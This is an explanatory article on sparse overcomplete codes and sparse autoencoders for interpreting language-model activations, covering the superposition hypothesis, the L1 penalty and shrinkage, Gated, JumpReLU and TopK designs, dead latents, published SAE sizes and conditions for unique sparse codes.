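# Sparse overcomplete codes in sparse autoencoders

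## What is a sparse overcomplete code?

A sparse overcomplete code describes a list of numbers as a weighted sum of a few patterns, chosen from a set that has more patterns than the list has entries. The idea developed in neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers applied it to photographs and recorded speech. Since 2023, its best-known use has been in studying language models. A small auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns the set of patterns from the numbers the model computes internally, and researchers look at which few patterns are in use on a given word. Many of the patterns seem to correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a topic, so they interest people who want to understand these models.

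### Activation vectors, dictionaries and codes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model holds a list of $d$ numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector $x$. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model in which $d$ was 512, one number for each neuron in the layer. In large models, $d$ is in the thousands.

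A vector of $d$ numbers is also an arrow in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow of length one. Much research on the internals of neural networks assumes that a direction can represent a property of the input, called a feature. For example, $x$ might extend far along one direction when the text is in French and far along another when it mentions a dog. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

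A dictionary is a set of $m$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$. Set them side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$, with $d$ rows and $m$ columns. A code $z$ is then a list of $m$ weights, one per direction, that rebuilds the activation vector:

$$x = Dz = z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_m v_m$$

Each coordinate of $z$ is a latent, which is active when its value is above zero. A code's L0 is its number of active latents. The code is sparse when L0 is small compared with $m$, and the dictionary is overcomplete when $m$ is greater than $d$. For a real network, the sum only approximates $x$, and most SAEs also add a constant vector to the sum.

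The width of an SAE is its number of latents, $m$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 (one latent per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron), and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096 latents.

A latent is a coordinate of a code fitted to data. A feature is a property that the network supposedly represents, and a latent may or may not match one, though many papers use "feature" for both. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the order of the columns in $D$ is arbitrary, so the numbering of latents carries no information.

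An autoencoder is a network with an encoder that turns the input into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into a copy of the input. In an ordinary autoencoder, the code is shorter than the input. To reduce an input of 512 numbers to a code of 50, for example, the network must learn a compact summary. Typically, most of those 50 numbers are non-zero on every input.

An SAE's code is longer than its input, so the code's length doesn't force the SAE to compress. With 1,024 non-negative latents for 512 neurons, an SAE could give every neuron one latent for positive values and one for negative values. It would copy every activation vector perfectly, but researchers would learn nothing from the code. A penalty on active latents during training rules this out.

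The two kinds of code also differ in geometry. If the decoder is linear, a code of length 50 confines every reconstruction to the same 50-dimensional subspace. A sparse code with two active latents confines each reconstruction to a plane, but the plane can differ from token to token, and a dictionary of 4,096 directions has 8,386,560 possible pairs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) introduces overcomplete dictionaries as a way to describe data spread across many low-dimensional subspaces.

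### Three directions in a plane

The smallest interesting case has $d = 2$ and $m = 3$. Take three directions of length one in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The three directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three weights doesn't change the vector they produce. For example, one code for the activation vector $x = (2, 0)$ is $(2, 0, 0)$, which is twice $v_1$. Another is $(3, 1, 1)$, because $3v_1 = (3, 0)$ and $v_2 + v_3 = (-1, 0)$. In general, $(2 + t, t, t)$ is a code for $x$ for any number $t$.

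This freedom is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read the code. The second latent is active in $(3, 1, 1)$ and inactive in $(2, 0, 0)$, but both codes satisfy $x = Dz$, so the equation doesn't determine whether that latent is active on this input. Overcompleteness causes the problem. Two directions that don't lie on one line would have fixed the weights, because there would be two equations for two unknowns. The third direction adds an unknown without adding an equation. With 4,096 directions that span a space of 512 dimensions, there are 3,584 more unknowns than equations.

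Requiring few non-zero entries removes the freedom. Among the codes $(2 + t, t, t)$, only $t = 0$ leaves a single non-zero weight. If weights can't be negative, which is the usual convention for SAEs, each point in the plane has exactly one code with at most two active latents. Subtracting a code's smallest weight from all three weights gives this code, because it leaves $x$ unchanged and makes at least one weight zero. For example, $(4, 3, 1)$ becomes $(3, 2, 0)$. Larger dictionaries need further conditions before the sparsest code is unique.

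Minimising the number of nonzero weights can give a different code from minimising their size. If negative weights are allowed, the code for $(2, 0)$ with the smallest sum of squares is $(\tfrac43, -\tfrac23, -\tfrac23)$, which uses all three directions. Minimising the sum of absolute values gives $(2, 0, 0)$, which uses only one. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 1997) made this comparison for two-dimensional data with three main axes, treating it as a choice between two priors on the weights. A Gaussian prior leads to minimising the sum of squares, while a Laplacian prior leads to minimising the sum of absolute values, which favours zeros. The paper also tested both priors on a 64-sample segment of speech, using a dictionary of 128 waves. Fitting the same sound took many more sizeable weights with the Gaussian prior.

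However, sparsity is an assumption about how $x$ was produced, and it can be wrong. Suppose the three directions stand for three real features and a text has all of them at equal strength. The true weights are $(1, 1, 1)$, the vector is $(0, 0)$, and the sparsest code is $(0, 0, 0)$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to show that having every feature on and having every feature off give the same vector, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the vector alone. If the true weights were $(3, 1, 1)$, the sparsest code would be $(2, 0, 0)$, which understates the first feature and misses the other two.

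### Sparse per input and sparse per latent

"Sparse" can mean that few latents are active on any one token, or that each latent is active on few tokens. L0 measures the first property by counting the latents active on a token. Neuroscientists call the first population sparseness and the second lifetime sparseness. The psychologist Graham explains both terms for brain cells in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*.

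Sparsity per token and sparsity per latent must agree on average, because counting the table's active cells by row or by column gives the same total. If a code of width 4,096 has an average of 20 active latents per token, then the average latent is active on 20 in 4,096 tokens, or about 0.5%. But every row can be sparse while a column is full, and vice versa. If there are four tokens and four latents, and every token activates only the first latent, each row is as sparse as a non-empty row can be. Yet the first latent is always on, so it can't help tell the tokens apart, and the other three are dead. If instead one token activates all four latents and the other tokens activate none, every column is sparse but one row is full.

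A common formula for either property is

$$S = 1 - \frac{E[r]^2}{E[r^2]}$$

where $r$ runs over one latent's values on many tokens, or over one token's values on many latents, and $E$ is the average. For a latent that takes a single positive value on a fraction $p$ of tokens and zero on the rest, $S$ works out at $1 - p$. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a modelling study of the visual cortex, applied the formula both ways to 256 model cells and 1,000 image patches, with the warning that under some coding schemes the two kinds of sparseness correlate surprisingly poorly.

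The sparsity penalty in SAE training applies to each token's code, so it encourages sparse rows. It doesn't directly stop a single latent from being active on a third of all text. But naming a latent "Korean text" makes a claim about its column, namely that the latent is active on Korean text and hardly anywhere else.

Graham also cautions that a code in the brain can be sparse for some collection of inputs but not for every possible input. The same is true of codes in networks. A dictionary that represents English prose with few active latents may need many more for computer programs if programs were rare in its training data.

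### Why expect such codes inside a network?

If each neuron represented one feature, the activation vector would already be a readable list, and nobody would need a dictionary. Some neurons do appear to work this way, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

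The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which would explain why its activity is hard to interpret. The overlap causes little interference because most features are absent from most inputs.

Shi and colleagues give an example of how much rarity helps. Two features, each either present or absent, have to share one number. The network stores the first feature minus the second, so a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero and both are missed. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of 100, both occur together in one input out of 10,000. A network that used the number only for the first feature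 would miss the second every time it occurred, which is once in 100 inputs. When each feature is present half the time, subtraction no longer misses fewer features than this dedicated scheme.

Reading the number this way requires a nonlinear cut-off at zero. With the cut-off, the readout captures about 99 percent of the variation in each feature when features are active one time in a hundred. The best linear readout captures only 50 percent, however rare the features are. A linear test can therefore underestimate how much information about a feature the activation vector contains.

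The three directions at 120 degrees behave in the same way. If one feature is active at strength 2, the projections of $x$ onto the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If two features are each active at strength 2, the projections are 1, 1 and −2, so the same step identifies the right two features but at half their strength. Researchers call this cross-talk between features "interference".

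In the plane the crowding is severe, since no three directions can keep their worst overlap below one half. (The overlap of two directions is the size of the cosine of the angle between them, so perpendicular directions have none.) Higher dimensions are roomier. A classical result, the Welch bound, says that among $m$ directions in $d$ dimensions some pair must overlap by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m - d}{d\,(m - 1)}}$$

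For three directions in the plane, the bound is exactly one half. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, it is about 0.04, which corresponds to an angle of more than 87 degrees. A real dictionary may well do worse than the bound, but there is room for many nearly perpendicular directions.

If a network works like this, its activation vectors are sparse weighted sums over an overcomplete dictionary, written $x = Dz$, where $z$ has a small L0 norm. An SAE is an attempt to find that dictionary from the activations alone.

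Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for an overcomplete code than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that two neurons can both be polysemantic even when they represent only two features. This happens if the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees then separates the features completely.

Bricken and colleagues found another reason a neuron can respond to several features, one that doesn't require superposition. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time, and each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, about 0.82. If the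 neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training favours the neuron that responds to two features because its loss is lower.

Barez and colleagues list superposition in large language models as an unproven hypothesis. They add that dictionary learning can find interpretable directions even without superposition, so an SAE with interpretable features doesn't prove that superposition occurs. Some researchers also dispute that neurons mix unrelated concepts as much as is usually claimed. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, though they think finding similar features in different models somewhat supports the first view.

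### From the visual cortex to language models

The idea that it is better to have few active units comes from research on the senses. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow proposed that the sensory system is organized to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. According to Graham, Barlow's proposal lacked a connection to the kind of input the brain receives. David Field provided that connection from 1987 on by studying the statistics of natural scenes.

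Olshausen and Field turned the idea into a working algorithm in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). They cut ten photographs of the American northwest into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and searched for 192 patterns whose weighted sums would rebuild the patches. To find them, they minimised a function with two terms, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. The resulting patterns were mostly small, oriented, edge-like strokes at various scales, much like the shapes that drive simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Principal components analysis, the standard way to find a data set's main axes of variation, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly look nothing like those shapes.

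Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse ingredients, and it recovered the ingredients, including ones that weren't perpendicular to each other. This was a cleaner test than the photographs because they could compare the results with the right answer, which SAE researchers mostly don't have.

The 1996 dictionary had 192 patterns for 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete by raw count, although the method allowed for it. The follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), addressed the overcomplete case. Lewicki and Sejnowski found that the 1996 algorithm tended to break down with more heavily overcomplete dictionaries, and they proposed a more robust one, also in 1997. They generated data by mixing three or four hidden sources into two channels. The learned directions matched those of the true sources in every case, but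 the strengths were less exact.

Signal processing researchers had meanwhile reached the same equation. During the 1990s, they worked on representing a given signal with a small subset of waves from a ready-made overcomplete dictionary. Later they worked on learning better dictionaries from data. In the 2010s, language researchers applied the decomposition to word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that represented words in the software of the time. They obtained longer lists, mostly zeros, with entries that were often easier to name.

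A few groups then tried dictionary learning on transformers, the networks behind today's language models, in one case with a dictionary that was not overcomplete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived version of a report Anthropic first published in 2024, observes that the role of neurons had changed. Olshausen and Field treated neurons as the sparse causes that explained an image, whereas work on language models treats neurons as the data and features as the sparse causes behind them.

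Bricken and colleagues published their SAE results in October 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues arrived at the approach independently at about the same time. Bricken's group had first tried several classical methods, which run a new search for a good code for every vector. They chose the SAE, which they call a weak dictionary-learning algorithm, partly because it could handle the 8 billion activation vectors they wanted to train on. The SAE computes each code in a single pass through a small network instead of searching, and the code is not guaranteed to be the sparsest one.

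## How does a sparse autoencoder compute the code?

A trained SAE computes a code from an activation vector with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off, and a second multiplication turns the code back into an activation vector. The first matrix is the encoder $W$, which has $m$ rows of length $d$, one per latent. The second is the dictionary $D$, called the decoder in this role. The network also has two lists of constants, called biases, and training sets all of these numbers.

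### One pass, step by step

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained became the standard design. It processes an activation vector $x$ as follows:

1. Subtract a bias $b$ of length $d$. This bias acts as a centre for the activation vectors, so the code only has to describe how $x$ departs from it.
2. Multiply by $W$ and add a second bias $c$ of length $m$. The results are the pre-activations $a$, one per latent. Apart from the biases, each one measures how strongly the vector points along that latent's encoder row.
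3. Set every negative pre-activation to zero and keep the others. This function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), and its output is the code $z$.
4. Multiply $z$ by $D$ and add $b$ back, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
5. During training, compare $\hat{x}$ with $x$ and adjust the matrices and biases to reduce the difference.

In symbols:

$$a = W(x - b) + c, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(a), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b$$

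With the same three directions at 120 degrees, both biases set to zero, and encoder rows equal to $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the input $x = (2, 0)$ has pre-activations $(2, -1, -1)$. The ReLU turns these into the code $(2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2v_1 = (2, 0)$, which equals $x$. The encoder computes this sparsest code without a search because $v_2$ and $v_3$ point away from $x$, so the ReLU sets their entries to zero.

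When two features are equally active, interference halves both values in the code. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct them, but the autoencoder would then reconstruct $(2, 0)$ as $(4, 0)$. No choice of $W$ and $c$ gives the right code for every input with this dictionary. The correct weight on $v_1$ is $x_1 + |x_2|/\sqrt3$ wherever that is positive, and the slope of this function changes abruptly along $v_1$, where its value is positive. A ReLU applied to a weighted sum changes slope only where its output reaches zero, so it can't match this function.

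Bricken and colleagues saw a benefit as well as a drawback in a weak encoder. They worried that a stronger method, one that searches for each code, might recover features that the language model itself can't read from its activations. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an ordinary layer of a language model, so it should be about as good at recovering features as the model is.

Some papers leave out the subtraction in step 1. This makes no difference to a finished SAE, because $W(x - b) + c$ equals $Wx + (c - Wb)$, and the constant $c - Wb$ can serve as the encoder's bias. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 language models, with the subtraction and then folded it into the encoder's bias.

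### The loss, and why it adds instead of counting

Nothing in those steps guarantees a sparse code. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, the ReLU removes negative values but leaves small positive ones, which can still add up to a dense code. The sparsity comes from the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i$$

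The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the code, known as the L1 penalty, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations, because rescaling them changes the error and the penalty by different factors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used a $\lambda$ of 5 after rescaling the activation vectors so that their average squared length was $d$.

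The penalty uses the sum of the latents rather than L0, the number of nonzero latents, even though L0 is what researchers want to keep small. Training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so it needs a penalty that responds to small changes. Lowering a latent from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves L0 unchanged, but it reduces the sum by 0.1 and therefore lowers the penalty by $0.1\lambda$. Any reduction of 0.1 has the same effect on the penalty, whether the latent started at 5 or at 0.1.

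The L1 penalty also produces exact zeros because its pull toward zero stays constant as a value shrinks. If a latent improves the reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty, its value goes all the way to zero. A penalty on squares would pull strongly on large values but very weakly on values near zero, so small values would remain. In the plane example, minimizing the sum and minimizing the number of nonzero values both give the code $(2, 0, 0)$.

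### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect: it also charges for the values that ought to stay. Suppose that a feature is present at strength $s$ along a direction of length one, and that a single latent represents it. The loss is $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the value that minimises it is

$$z = \max\left(0,\; s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with $\lambda = 1$ in which a feature of strength 1 is reconstructed at one half. With the same $\lambda$, the vector $(2, 0)$ gets the code $(1.5, 0, 0)$. Its loss is $0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75$, less than the loss of 2 for the perfect reconstruction. Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage, and statisticians knew it well from the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. Every feature loses the same amount,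 so weak features lose the largest share of their strength.

To measure shrinkage in real SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated the scaling factor that would bring the reconstructions closest to the originals. For SAEs with the L1 penalty, the factor was above 1 and grew as $\lambda$ rose. In the OpenAI study *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the latent values that would best rebuild the activation vector. For SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, these values were on average higher than the ones the encoder had produced.

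Both groups tried a version of training with the penalty and rescaling the values afterwards, but this recovered only part of the accuracy that a better design achieved. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the directions of a finished SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the accuracy gap between the SAE and their new design remained. The penalty therefore seems to reduce accuracy mainly by leading the SAE to learn worse directions during training, rather than by shrinking the values.

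### Why decoder directions have length one

The L1 penalty can also be reduced without making the code sparser. Dividing every encoder weight and bias by ten and multiplying the dictionary directions by ten leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged, but reduces the sum of the code to a tenth. In the plane, $(2, 0)$ would have the code $(0.2, 0, 0)$ with a first direction of $(10, 0)$. If nothing prevented this, training would keep rescaling in the same way, and the penalty would soon have no effect.

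Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by resetting every dictionary direction to length one during training. *Scaling Monosemanticity* left the lengths free and charged for them instead, with the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \,\|v_i\|$$

where $\|v_i\|$ is the length of direction $i$. Shrinking $z_i$ and stretching $v_i$ by the same factor then saves nothing.

Designs without an L1 penalty don't need either measure. Gao and colleagues still rescaled the directions after every step, which they found slightly improved the reconstruction, and McDougall and colleagues also rescaled them. Fixed lengths also make codes easier to read, because a latent's value is then the length of its contribution to the activation vector, so one can compare two latents directly.

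### Separating detection from measurement

The encoder does two jobs at once. It decides which latents are active, and it estimates how strong each one is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that the L1 penalty is useful for the first job and harmful for the second, and they designed the Gated SAE to separate them:

$$z = \mathbf{1}\left[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b) + c_{\text{gate}} > 0\right] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b) + c_{\text{mag}}\right)$$

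The bracket is the gate, which is 1 for each latent that passes and 0 for the rest. The other factor estimates the strengths, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Two full encoders would double the number of encoder weights, so each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the corresponding row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned positive number. This adds only two numbers per latent to the ordinary design.

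The gate's output jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful slope for training. The loss has three terms. The first is the usual squared error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate's pre-activations, before they become zeros and ones. This penalty alone would close every gate, so the third term penalizes the error when a frozen copy of the decoder rebuilds $x$ from those same positive values. The L1 penalty still shrinks the gate's values, but they no longer set the strengths in the code.

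In tests on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs produced reconstructions with almost no shrinkage, and at many places in the networks they needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for equal fidelity. Gated SAEs take up to 1.5 times as much computation to train, so the ordinary SAEs in the test had 50 percent more latents to make the comparison fair. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that ordinary SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents that add to L0 and contribute little, and that pruning these might close some of the gap.

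### JumpReLU

Because its two encoders share directions, a Gated SAE is equivalent to a simpler network with one encoder and a different cut-off. The function is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where each latent has its own positive threshold $\theta$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, built an SAE directly around this function.

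A threshold can remove weak, spurious activations without shrinking strong ones. Suppose that a latent for French has a pre-activation of 3 on French text and between −1 and 0.5 on other text. With a ReLU, the latent would be weakly active on much of the other text. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.5 would prevent this, but it would also reduce the activation on French to 2.5, which is shrinkage again. A threshold of 1 sets the activation on other text to zero and keeps the activation on French at 3.

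The JumpReLU SAE drops the L1 penalty and charges for the count itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents. The count has no useful slope on any single input, as before. But its average over many inputs does. If a threshold rises slightly, the latent switches off on the few tokens where its pre-activation was just above the old threshold, and the average count falls a little. The slope of the average loss works out as

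$$\frac{\partial\, E[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = (G_i - \lambda)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common pre-activations at the threshold are, and $G_i$ is the average increase in squared error from dropping the latent on tokens where its pre-activation is at the threshold. The threshold rises when $G_i$ is less than the penalty $\lambda$ and falls when $G_i$ is greater.

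In practice, training estimates this slope from the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. A very narrow window contains too few tokens and gives a noisy estimate, while a wide one gives a biased estimate. This method is a type of straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate slope where a jump has no usable one. The sparsity penalty changes only the thresholds. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder weights only to reconstruct $x$, so the penalty doesn't shrink the values that pass the threshold.

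For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the number of active latents and a chosen target, which pushes the number up when it is below the target and down when it is above. A penalty on each active latent always pushes the number down, and researchers have to use trial and error to find the $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0. McDougall and colleagues also penalised latents that are active too often, because a few latents in the JumpReLU SAEs from *Jumping Ahead* (fewer than 0.06 percent, at a width of 131,000) fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. This second penalty eliminated such latents completely.

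### TopK

Gao and colleagues took a more direct route. Their SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W(x - b)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

TopK comes from the k-sparse autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey (2013). In the plane with $k = 1$, the pre-activations $(2, -1, -1)$ become $(2, 0, 0)$, as they did with the ReLU. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage a penalty causes and has no $\lambda$ to tune. Whoever trains the SAE chooses L0 directly. When Gao and colleagues repeated their shrinkage test on TopK SAEs, the best values were no higher on average than the encoder's.

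A TopK SAE amounts to a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly $k$ latents are active. Gao and colleagues consider this fixed number a weakness, since some tokens presumably need more latents than others. A variant called BatchTopK sets only the average number of active latents per token across a batch.

All three designs reconstruct activations better than the ReLU design at a given L0, but how they rank against each other is less clear. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Gao and colleagues found TopK about equal to Gated SAEs in reconstruction error, and best overall when they also measured the effect on the language model's predictions. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU beat Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity and was at least as good as TopK. Each group's own design matched or beat the others in its own tests.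 JumpReLU has the practical advantage of handling each latent separately, whereas TopK has to partly sort the pre-activations of every token.

None of this proves that the codes are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent. It could have a direction for every possible activation vector and reconstruct them all perfectly, but its code would reveal no structure.

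### Dead latents

Some latents stop being active during training and never recover. If a latent's value is zero on every input, it contributes nothing to any reconstruction. Small changes to its encoder row or its dictionary direction then make no difference to the loss, so training doesn't change either. A latent is usually called dead if it hasn't been active in 10 million tokens.

Dead latents are most common in large SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, about 2 percent of latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35 percent at 4 million and 65 percent at 34 million. The largest SAE therefore had only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it.

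Bricken and colleagues dealt with the problem by periodically resetting the encoder weights of dead latents to match inputs that the SAE rebuilt badly. Gao and colleagues preferred a continuous correction, an auxiliary loss they call AuxK. After the normal pass, they compute what the reconstruction missed, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use only those to build an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the missing part. The full loss becomes

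$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

The second term trains the dead latents by moving their directions towards whatever the live latents fail to reconstruct, until some of them become useful enough to enter the normal code. It adds about 10 percent to the compute needed for training.

The encoder's initial weights also affect how many latents die. Gao and colleagues began training with each encoder row parallel to the matching dictionary direction, as in the plane example, and then let the two diverge. Each latent presumably starts out responding to vectors it can help rebuild. With this initialization and the auxiliary loss, only 7 percent of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen language models, uses the same auxiliary loss with the same weight, and almost all of its SAEs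 ended training with a negligible number of dead latents.

### Sizes in practice

The 2024 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were the first trained on the leading companies' latest models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed $d$ for these models. More recent public SAEs are far narrower and cover models whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026. In June, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described another set for Qwen models trained to follow instructions.

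| SAEs | Language model | Function | $d$ | Width $m$ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet | ReLU | undisclosed | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 on average |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | TopK | undisclosed | up to 16 million | 32 to 512 in scaling tests |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | JumpReLU | varies by model | 16,000 to 1 million | targets from 10 to 150 |
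| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | TopK | 2,048 to 5,120 | 32,768 to 131,072 | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | JumpReLU | 2,048 | 16,000 and 65,000 | 80 or 160 |

A width of 16 times $d$ is common. *Qwen-Scope* uses it for all its ordinary models, and goes up to 64 times for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts on each token. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a 2025 SAE for Llama 3.1 8B from the AI company Goodfire, which also has a factor of 16, with 65,536 latents for 4,096 dimensions. For everyday use of Gemma Scope 2, Google recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60 in *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the notes that accompany one of the downloads.

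With 50 active latents out of 32,768, only about 0.15 percent of the code is non-zero. L0 has to stay well below $d$, or the SAE can rebuild the vector without finding sparse structure. Gao and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768. At $k = 512$, the SAE learned many latents that were rather like principal components and were active on a large share of tokens.

ReLU SAEs are still in use. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (August 2026) tests ReLU SAEs for Mistral-7B, along with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs for other language models.

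Explained variance is harder to summarise, because it depends on the layer, the width and L0 together. Its definition is

$$1 - \frac{E\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{E\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. An SAE that always returned the average would score zero. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs all explained at least 65 percent. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the unexplained share from width and $k$. At a width of 131,072, it gives about 58 percent explained with 32 active latents and 66 percent with 128. Part of the formula doesn't depend on width at all. With 32 active latents, about 20 percent of the variance would stay unexplained however many latents the SAE had.

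An SAE can also reconstruct most of the variance and still lose information that the language model uses. Researchers check for this by replacing the activations with their reconstructions while the model runs and measuring how much worse it predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation. A more common score, which compares the damage with that of replacing the activations with zeros, was 98.2 percent for the same SAE. Using zeros damages the predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Explained variance and prediction quality can also respond differently to sparsity. In experiments by He and colleagues, raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance of their SAEs but generally improved the language model's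 predictions.

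## When does an activation determine its sparse code?

An SAE's encoder is meant to recover the latents that make up an activation vector. No encoder can do this reliably when two different codes produce the same vector. Whether training finds the right dictionary is a separate problem, so here we assume that the dictionary $D$ is known and correct, and that $x = Dz$ holds exactly for a code $z$ with at most $K$ non-zero entries. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, gives conditions under which $x$ determines $z$.

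### The spark

Suppose that two different codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $K$ non-zero entries, produce the same $x$. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2K$ non-zero entries. So among some $2K$ or fewer directions there is a weighted sum that equals zero, which means these directions are linearly dependent. The smallest number of linearly dependent directions in $D$ is its spark. If

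$$K < \tfrac12\,\mathrm{spark}(D)$$

then no such pair of codes exists, and a code with $K$ non-zero entries is the unique sparsest code for its vector. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trace this condition to work by Donoho and Elad from 2003.

The three directions in the plane have spark 3, because any two of them are independent but all three sum to zero. The condition therefore holds for $K = 1$ but not for $K = 2$. Codes with two non-zero entries need not be unique. Since $v_1 + v_2 = -v_3$, the codes $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, -1)$ give the same vector, and the second is sparser.

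Requiring non-negative entries rules out $(0, 0, -1)$ and, in the plane example, makes codes with up to two active latents unique, although the spark only guarantees uniqueness for codes with one. For any dictionary, non-negative codes with at most $K$ active latents are all unique exactly when every non-trivial weighted sum of the dictionary's vectors that equals zero has more than $K$ positive weights or more than $K$ negative ones. In the plane example, all three weights have the same sign, so uniqueness holds for $K = 2$ but fails for $K = 3$.

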